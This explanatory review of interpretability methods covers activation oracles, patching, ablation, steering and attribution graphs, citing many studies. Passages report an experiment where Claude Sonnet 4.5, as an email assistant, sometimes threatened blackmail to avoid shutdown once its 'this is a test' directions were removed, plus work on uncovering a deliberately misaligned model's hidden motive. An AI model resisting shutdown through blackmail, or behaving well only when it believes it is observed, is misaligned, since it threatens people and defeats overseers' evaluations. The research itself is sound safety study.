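| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| The oracle's probability for each of 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

In one pair of examples, an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement among the samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Scoring candidates works best, partly because oracles writing freely often produce words like "secret" or "password". This method requires a list of possible answers, which exists for US states but not for an unknown hidden goal. The success rate also varied about tenfold between secret words, so an oracle's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether any particular answer is right.

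An oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that it is absent. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from a model with a secret word made the oracle worse at reading that word, though they had expected it to improve. On models trained to give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

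A probe could still recover the word from these oracles' internal activations, so the information reached them even though their answers left it out. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in some of its middle layers partly restored the word's probability. The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, and the effect was less clear for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. The results are still a good reason not to train an oracle on the suspect model and then take its failure to report a secret as evidence that there is none.

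### Leads that other evidence confirmed

Verbalisers have still produced some correct hypotheses. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible cue in the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language.

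In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, made with a different method, supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent had to discover the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing that model's training data. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one.

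Editing a description can also change what a model writes. For the carrot couplet, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and made similar changes throughout the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation at the end of the first line. The model then switched to a "mouse" or "house" rhyme about half the time.

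This could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more informative. A prompt asked Claude for an odd number but said that even numbers would be rewarded, and Claude usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and adding the resulting difference vector to Claude's activations made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not mention them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld give a safer reading, that the added vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so the result shows that the activation affects the choice but not that it represents a belief. The result was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

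None of these successes relied on a description alone. Anthropic advises reading for themes rather than single claims, and confirming findings by other means. If a verbaliser produces "Texas" for the Dallas prompt, the analyst should check whether the word recurs at neighbouring tokens, and whether an ordinary copy of the model gives the same answer from the text alone. If the copy does, the description adds little. A probe trained on other cities can then test whether the activation contains information about the state, but finding out whether the answer "Austin" depended on that information requires changing the activation.

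## Changing activations to test what the answer depends on

An analyst can test whether the answer "Austin" depended on an activation by changing that activation during a run and letting the remaining layers compute an answer from the new value. The analyst can remove the activation (ablation), replace it with its value from another run (patching) or add a chosen vector to it (steering).

### Running a patching experiment

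A patching experiment on the Dallas prompt requires four choices:

1. A contrasting prompt. "The capital of the state containing Oakland is" changes only the city and should lead to "Sacramento".
2. A site, such as the output of one attention head at the word "is".
3. A replacement value, here the same head's output from the other run.
4. A measure, here the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".

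Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −2 on the Oakland prompt. The analyst runs the Oakland prompt again with the Dallas activation copied in, and the difference rises to 2.5. The patch has closed 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 75%

The model now answers "Austin". A patch that raised the difference only to −0.5 would restore 25% and leave the answer as "Sacramento", so counting only changed answers can miss a real effect. The shares for different sites need not add up to 100%, because a change at an early site also changes the later ones.

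The contrasting prompt limits what the experiment can detect. Both prompts ask for a capital, so a head that represents "capital" has much the same output in both runs, and patching it has little effect even if the answer depends on it. Detecting that head would require a contrasting prompt that asks for something else, such as "The largest city of the state containing Dallas is". Patching the vector at "is" after the last layer is also uninformative, because that vector completely determines the logits and patching it always restores 100%.

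Ablation and steering can also act on a single direction v, a vector of length 1. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along v, giving h − (h · v)v. Steering adds v multiplied by a strength α, giving h + αv. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and steering with a strength of 2 gives (5, 4).

### Sufficient and necessary activations

Copying the Dallas activation into the Oakland run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce "Austin" when everything else comes from the Oakland prompt. Copying the Oakland activation into the Dallas run tests whether the Dallas activation is necessary, meaning that the model stops answering "Austin" without it. Ablating the activation in the Dallas run also tests necessity.

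The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two heads each supply evidence for Texas, and the model answers "Austin" if it gets evidence from at least one. Patching one head into the Oakland run changes the answer to "Austin", but replacing that head in the Dallas run changes nothing because the other still supplies the evidence. If the model answers "Austin" only when it gets evidence from both heads, patching one into the Oakland run doesn't change the answer, while replacing one in the Dallas run removes "Austin". Someone who ran only one test could therefore call a head crucial when the other test would make it look irrelevant, or the reverse.

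### Information that is present but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched in both directions and compared the results with probes. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and gives each one a token. An extra summary token, called CLS, gathers information from the others and provides the final answer.

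In one experiment, researchers took an image with two shapes, made a copy with one shape removed, and swapped the shared shape's activations between the two images. Swapping them in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1, depending on the direction of the patch. The shape's token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image, although probes could recover the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count more than 90% of the time, but patching had no effect.

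The summary token showed a similar mismatch. A probe could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only when done in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers attention is still writing new information into the summary token. If so, information from the other, unpatched tokens can overwrite the patched value. Huang and Chang saw these patterns in 20 pairs of images with one small model.

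In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. A probe on the model's activations separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in a feature would shift the model's preference for "True". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

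They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. The shared set consisted of features that ranked fairly high on both lists.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Chosen by direction and by how active they were | 17.6% | 39.9% |

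The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's score over three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. The paper's title still overstates its results, because removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model did use some of the information the probe detected. Direction alone failed to identify the important features. The gradient ranking did no better, so a high gradient is also weak evidence that a model relies on a feature.

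The shared features seem to push the model towards saying "True", whatever the facts, so the changed answers don't show that the researchers had found features for deception. In a run on 800 statements, removing the features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

### Damage, unfamiliar values and backups

Removing part of a model can make it worse at everything, so an ablation needs controls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, removed a direction that separates text from images in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both. Accuracy on navigation puzzles written in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logic problems rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions produced as large a gap between the two kinds of task, and neither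 did directions chosen to remove just as much of the activation. These controls make it hard to attribute the result to general damage.

The same team found a similar result in two of their models, which have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Probes could recover spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing that information did not harm performance on spatial tasks more than on other tasks.

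A replacement value can also be one that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 10.5 for cities in Texas and 9.5 for cities in California, and later layers have adapted to values near 10. For a Texas city, setting the output to zero changes it by 10.5, although the two states differ by only 1. If the model then produces nonsense, it depended on the constant part of the signal, which is the same for both states. Replacing the output with the average, 10, or the value from the Oakland run, 9.5, tests the part that depends on the state.

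Steering can easily push a model's activations far outside their usual range. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), Jung, Kim and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then added the probe's direction to the activations of OLMo-3.1-32B as it wrote. This raised and lowered the proportion of such events as intended, but only at 16 and 32 times the direction's usual standard deviation, and with some loss of quality. The result is good evidence that the direction can influence a story, but weak evidence that it does so when the model writes normally. In a pilot, the same method gave no comparable control over Gemma, although probes predicted its next events at least as well. This doesn't prove that Gemma doesn't use the information, since steering at another layer or along another direction might have worked.

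Other components can make up for a component that the analyst removes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and colleagues showing that normally inactive later components can take over when an earlier one is removed. Suppose head A adds 3 points to the logit difference for "Austin" and a later head B adds 1. If B adds 3 when A is missing, ablating A lowers the total only from 4 to 3, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that A had contributed 1 point.

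Holding B at its original value during the ablation reveals the full drop of 3, which measures how much A directly contributed to this answer. The drop of 1 from a plain ablation measures how much worse the model would do without A. Someone tracing an answer usually wants to know A's direct contribution.

### Directions that open a dormant route

Patching a single direction can make a model use a route that played no part in its original answer. Makelov and colleagues show this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always zero, so x reaches the output only through the third.

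Now suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for input 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third number, which normally carries the signal. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and transfers it to the second, which does affect the output but is normally zero.

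The team found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John in Munigety's experiment, where the right answer is "Mary". They patched in information about the order of the names from a contrasting sentence that named John first, to try to make the model answer "John". They used training to search for the single direction that did this best, once in the hidden activations of an MLP layer and once in the residual stream. A fall of 100% in the table means that the average logit difference between the names dropped to zero.

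| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet one direction inside it seemed to carry almost half of the signal. Removing the part of that direction that cannot affect the layer's output eliminated most of its effect. The layer turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

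Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that a good explanation may well include a disconnected part, because activations vary naturally in directions that later layers ignore. They applied the test to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After they removed the disconnected part of its direction, the patch raised the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the true explanation failed the test.

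That calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, changes the output to 5, so the true direction passes. The false direction also passes after rescaling, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test therefore can't distinguish the true direction from the false one in the toy network under either calculation, and Wu and colleagues are right that it proves less there than it seems to. The test is more informative on GPT-2, because its layer has 768 dimensions that affect the output.

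Wu and colleagues also argue that changing 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, since they have seen rates of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer. They also concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, though they think this is unlikely.

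For someone tracing an answer, the result for the whole layer matters more than the word. Replacing everything in the layer did not weaken the original answer, so the direction's effect is poor evidence that the model relied on the layer to find the name. Patching the whole component as well as the direction is an easy check, and a direction with a much larger effect than the component that contains it deserves suspicion.

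Dormant routes may also explain a puzzle about editing facts. Researchers have used patching to locate the layer that stores a fact, then changed the fact with a small edit to that layer's parameters. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that such edits can work even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, so the layer that patching identifies is not necessarily the best one to edit. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit of this kind, so the edit could also work by opening a dormant route. An edit to layer 20 that makes a model answer "Houston" to the Dallas prompt therefore doesn't show that layer 20 held the original fact.

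### Swapping concepts inside Claude

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports one of the largest sets of such experiments on a commercial model. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, in Claude's middle layers.

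They then swapped "spider" for "ant". The program measures how much of each direction the activation contains and exchanges the two amounts. For example, an activation with 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" becomes one with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. When they made this swap at every token position, Claude answered "6" instead of "8".

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeats the test on 50 prompts that require an intermediate step the model doesn't state. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

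The swap might have worked only because the direction for "ant" contained some of the direction for "6", in which case the researchers would have been inserting the answer itself. To test this, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

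In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B that did not show this pattern. Swapping the intermediate concept had some effect on factual questions, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are so closely related inside the model that changing one directly changes the other. The experiments on arithmetic and poetry also failed, possibly because of an error or because Qwen is a weaker model, but those on translation between languages succeeded. Nanda still finds Anthropic's main claim convincing, partly because of the timing difference in Claude.

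The study also includes a case where information is present in the activations but Claude uses it for only some tasks. The researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations while it read the question. Claude answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in every task, so the lens alone could not have shown which answers depended on it. The pattern held across eight passages.

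This kind of swap can fail to change the answer even when the answer depends on the concept. The team swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in the model's activations as it answered questions about them, for example exchanging France for China in a question about the capital. The answer followed the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, as with numbers. The model may compute with numbers in some other way, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

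To check how much the lens was missing, the researchers built a separate probe for each intermediate concept and split its direction into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder might have acted by causing later layers to recompute the concept, so they repeated the swap while holding the lens directions at their original values. The rate fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions.

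The results are harder to interpret when the model writes a long response. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. The model never threatened blackmail in the normal runs, but sometimes did after the researchers removed the directions for those and related words. Anthropic concludes that the model may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda points out that removing the directions also makes the model less likely to write such words, which could itself change what it does next. Nanda still expects the removal to have some effect beyond this, because in the normal runs the model made no threats even when it had not written that the scenario looked like a test.

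## Building and testing a mechanistic explanation of an answer

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's activations changes its answer from 8 to 6, which is good evidence that the answer depends on the concept. It doesn't show how the concept got there, or how later layers got from an animal to a number. A mechanistic explanation has to show both by identifying the parts of the model involved in the computation, what each part does and how they connect. It also has to make predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

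### Requirements for an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four requirements:

- The explanation is about the model itself, the network that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token. It is not about the chat system around the model, which may also run searches and other tools.
- It refers to things that exist in the model. A useful fiction that happens to predict the answers does not qualify.
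- It gives a continuous chain of causes from the prompt to the answer, with no unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so some experimental result would count against it.

"The model wrote 'Austin' because training rewards accurate predictions" does not meet the third requirement because it gives a purpose but no steps. "Texts that mention Dallas and a capital usually mention Austin" also fails to meet it because it describes only a correlation.

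Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the school method of addition both give 95 for 36 + 59, so the school method is behaviourally faithful on this sum. But it is the wrong explanation of Haiku's answer, because Haiku estimated the total and worked out the last digit along separate pathways.

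Labelling an activation "Texas" also requires evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on work by Harding, say that an activation represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and changing the activation can make the model mistake one case for another. A probe can test whether the activation carries the information, and an ablation can test whether the model uses it. Replacing the "Texas" activation with a "California" one and getting "Sacramento" shows that changing the activation can cause such a mistake.

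### The circuit that finds "Mary"

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to meet this standard in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They looked for the circuit that makes GPT-2 small answer "Mary" when given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across many such sentences, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

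They started at the logits and worked backwards, using a form of patching that changes only the route from one attention head to a chosen target. The main steps they found were:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before.
2. At the last word, S-inhibition heads pick up this signal and reduce the attention that later heads give to "John".
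3. Name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The team located the heads and also tested whether they played these roles. For example, they simulated a name-mover head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name's logit was among the five highest. This happened more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Some detect the repeated name in another way, and two lower the logit of the right name. Eight more are backups for the name-mover heads. When the team removed all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups took over.

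Wang and colleagues then measured the circuit in three ways. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names.

**Faithfulness** compares the circuit with the model:

gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. This is a measure of behavioural faithfulness only.

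**Completeness** compares them again after removing the same set of heads, K, from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two separate pathways, either of which produces a logit difference of 4. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that pathway from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, which shows that the circuit is missing something. For GPT-2, removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced small differences between the circuit's score and the model's. But when the team searched for the sets with the largest differences, they found some as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, so the circuit is incomplete.

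**Minimality** checks that every head, v, matters in at least some situation:

minimality score = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

K has to be removed first because some components can back up others. In the example with two pathways, removing a head from one pathway changes nothing unless the other pathway has already been removed. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

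Faithfulness is not enough, as a comparison with a simpler circuit shows. This circuit, which left out the backup heads and the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the model's score, closer than the full circuit did. But when the team removed whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model kept working much better.

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, as Wang and colleagues propose, then repeating both names should confuse it. They tested this with passages that introduced both people, added a sentence about Mary's good day, and then had John give someone a bottle of milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these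 examples without knowing the circuit, but this is still a better test than most explanations get.

The explanation has a large gap because it does not cover the MLPs. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task.

### Building an attribution graph

The GPT-2 circuit describes average behaviour over a set of similar sentences. An attribution graph describes one answer to one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure that Anthropic used for the Dallas prompt:

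1. Train a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs.
2. Run the prompt and record where the replacement differs from the original.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence.
5. Label the remaining features and group similar ones.
6. Change features in the original model and check the predicted effects.

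The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

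The replacement for a small 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, in a test set that left out the easiest ones. To build the graph for a prompt, the software therefore adds the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an "error node" and fixes the attention weights at their values from the original run. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

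Holding the attention weights fixed makes the connections simple to calculate:

connection from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 from "Texas" features, 2 from "say a capital" features, 0.5 directly from "Dallas" features and 1 from error nodes. The total is 6.5, and about 15% of it comes from the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The graph predicts that setting the "Texas" features to zero would reduce the input to 3.5.

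Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The pruning program adds up each node's influence on the answer along every route and keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections, but hundreds of nodes can remain.

People then group the features by hand. For example, on a prompt asking for an acronym, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they could be grouped because only the word's first letter mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that produced all the groups they needed. Different groupings can suggest different explanations of the same graph, so it matters that Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention.

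### Checking the Dallas graph

In the Dallas graph, one branch runs through "Texas" and the other through "say a capital", and they meet at "Austin". If the graph is right, researchers should be able to disrupt either branch and leave the other working.

The experiments mostly agreed with the proposed explanation. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. The effects on the model's answers were more informative. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name the capitals of other states, so it still gave the right kind of answer but for the wrong state. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give completions that were not capitals.

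Ameisen and colleagues explain that when a graph shows a direct connection from one feature to another, suppressing the first will almost certainly weaken the second, because the experiment holds the attention weights at the same fixed values as the graph. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, and the real test is whether the effect continues to later features and the answer. So for the Dallas prompt, the changed answers deserve much more weight than the weakening of "Texas" when the team suppressed "Dallas".

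The team also had to intervene strongly, usually pushing features to a negative multiple of their original activation, instead of to zero, to change the answer. They suspect that this compensates for parts of the mechanism that their features miss. When they replaced Texas with a place that was not a US state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. The swap from Texas to California is good evidence that a route runs from the state to the capital, but it can't show how much of the original answer came through that route and how much through the direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

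Predictions can also fail in detail. On the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into such patterns. The broad division between the size of the sum and its last digit held up better than this more detailed explanation.

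Across 20 prompts on the research model, the graph's estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. Agreement was worse over long distances. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original model had shifted in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but they diverged substantially over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain, and an analyst should test the end of a chain directly.

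### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, but this is a judgement rather than a measured success rate. They add that even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much is lost to error nodes. Completeness (a different measure from Wang and colleagues' completeness) is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or prompt tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node. Suppose an answer gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt, and the rest of each input comes from error nodes. Completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8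 = 64%. One representative graph for the research model had a completeness of 80% and a replacement score of 61%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was harder to reproduce, with an average transcoder reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% for the research model.

Pruning a graph lowers its completeness further. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 87% with 236 nodes and 70% in the default version with 55 nodes. The diagrams in the published case studies show even less than the pruned graphs. The team deliberately left out features for obvious facts, such as that a prompt is about mathematics, and did not measure how much the final diagrams explained.

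Sometimes the errors hide the part of the computation an analyst wants to explain. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what triggered the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, which is a problem when a model answers because a feature has been switched off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why it made up a fact about someone, an analyst would need to know why those features were inactive.

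### Why a head attends to a word

The largest gap in the explanation comes from taking the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph showed that this answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word rather than another, which is what needs explaining. The same gap appeared with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", to the letter B in the prompt without showing how the model picked that option.

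Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's queries and keys both depend on the residual stream, so if features describe the residual stream at each position, the attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

score = sum over pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × the head's weight for that pair) + remainder

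Suppose a feature for expecting an aunt's name has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt", and a feature for being an aunt's name has an activation of 3 at "Sally". If the head's weight for this pair of features is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 points to the attention score. If a more general match between expecting a name and being a name adds 1 point and the remainder is 0.5, the total score is 4.5. A competing word with a score of 1.5 gets about a twentieth of the attention weight that "Sally" gets.

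In Haiku, the heads that copied "Sally" did combine a general search for names with a specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the specific feature from what those heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

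For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to the option whose text activated a "correct answer" feature. Weakening that feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. But the researchers could not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

In another case, the researchers asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" They expected it to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check simple sums. This is a good reason to build the graph before settling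 on an explanation, because a probe for "yellow" might well have appeared to confirm the wrong one.

The extension also has to identify which heads carried each connection. With ten heads per layer, two features five layers apart could connect through 100,000 chains of five heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer, but connections through the MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the original prompt. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes an alternative, the multitoken transcoder, which replaces attention layers with features. Kamath and colleagues found that its errors accumulated from layer to layer.

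The pairs explain a head's score for one word, but the attention weight on that word also depends on the scores of every other word, so an analyst still has to work out why competing words scored low. In the Dallas graph, the connection from "Dallas" to "is" relies on heads that move information between the two positions. A complete explanation would require this analysis for those heads too.

### Newer work on coverage, automation and model size

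*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which an attention head compares queries with keys into a few interpretable components, and attributes high attention scores to features that line up within them. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for viewing a head's behaviour over a wide range of text. This is useful because Kamath and colleagues labelled heads by their role on one prompt and did not expect them to have only that role elsewhere.

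Automatic circuit searches now replace much of the manual patching. They usually score every connection with gradients, average the scores over many examples and keep enough of the highest-scoring connections to reproduce most of the behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that this averaging can merge different mechanisms. They searched for a single circuit using a mixture of additions and questions about which object was in which box. On Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits found for each task separately scored 0.12 or less on the other task. The combined circuit therefore contained two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its faithfulness score.

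The same problem can occur within a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure or adding a third person to the Mary and John sentences. Each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs, and in only 3 of 21 for the Mary and John task. Anyone who explains an answer by citing a published circuit should therefore test that circuit on the exact prompt. To address the problem, Rai and colleagues group examples by their patterns of connection scores before searching for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses.

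Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also ablate the circuit for a different task, a control that Wang and colleagues did not use. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, this did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points under one search method. Many of these components seem to be ones the model needs for every task. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, but on a typical task the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of each example's circuit. This makes it hard to describe a task in terms of neurons, but it matters less for explaining one answer, which only requires the neurons that mattered on that prompt. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features do not solve the problem.

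Language models can run such investigations too, but well-known circuits are poor tests of whether they do it well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary and John circuit, with head numbers taken from published work. GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the repeated name's logit, when in fact they change where the name-mover heads attend. An agent that appears to discover this circuit may be repeating what it learned in training, so a convincing test needs a circuit that nobody has published.

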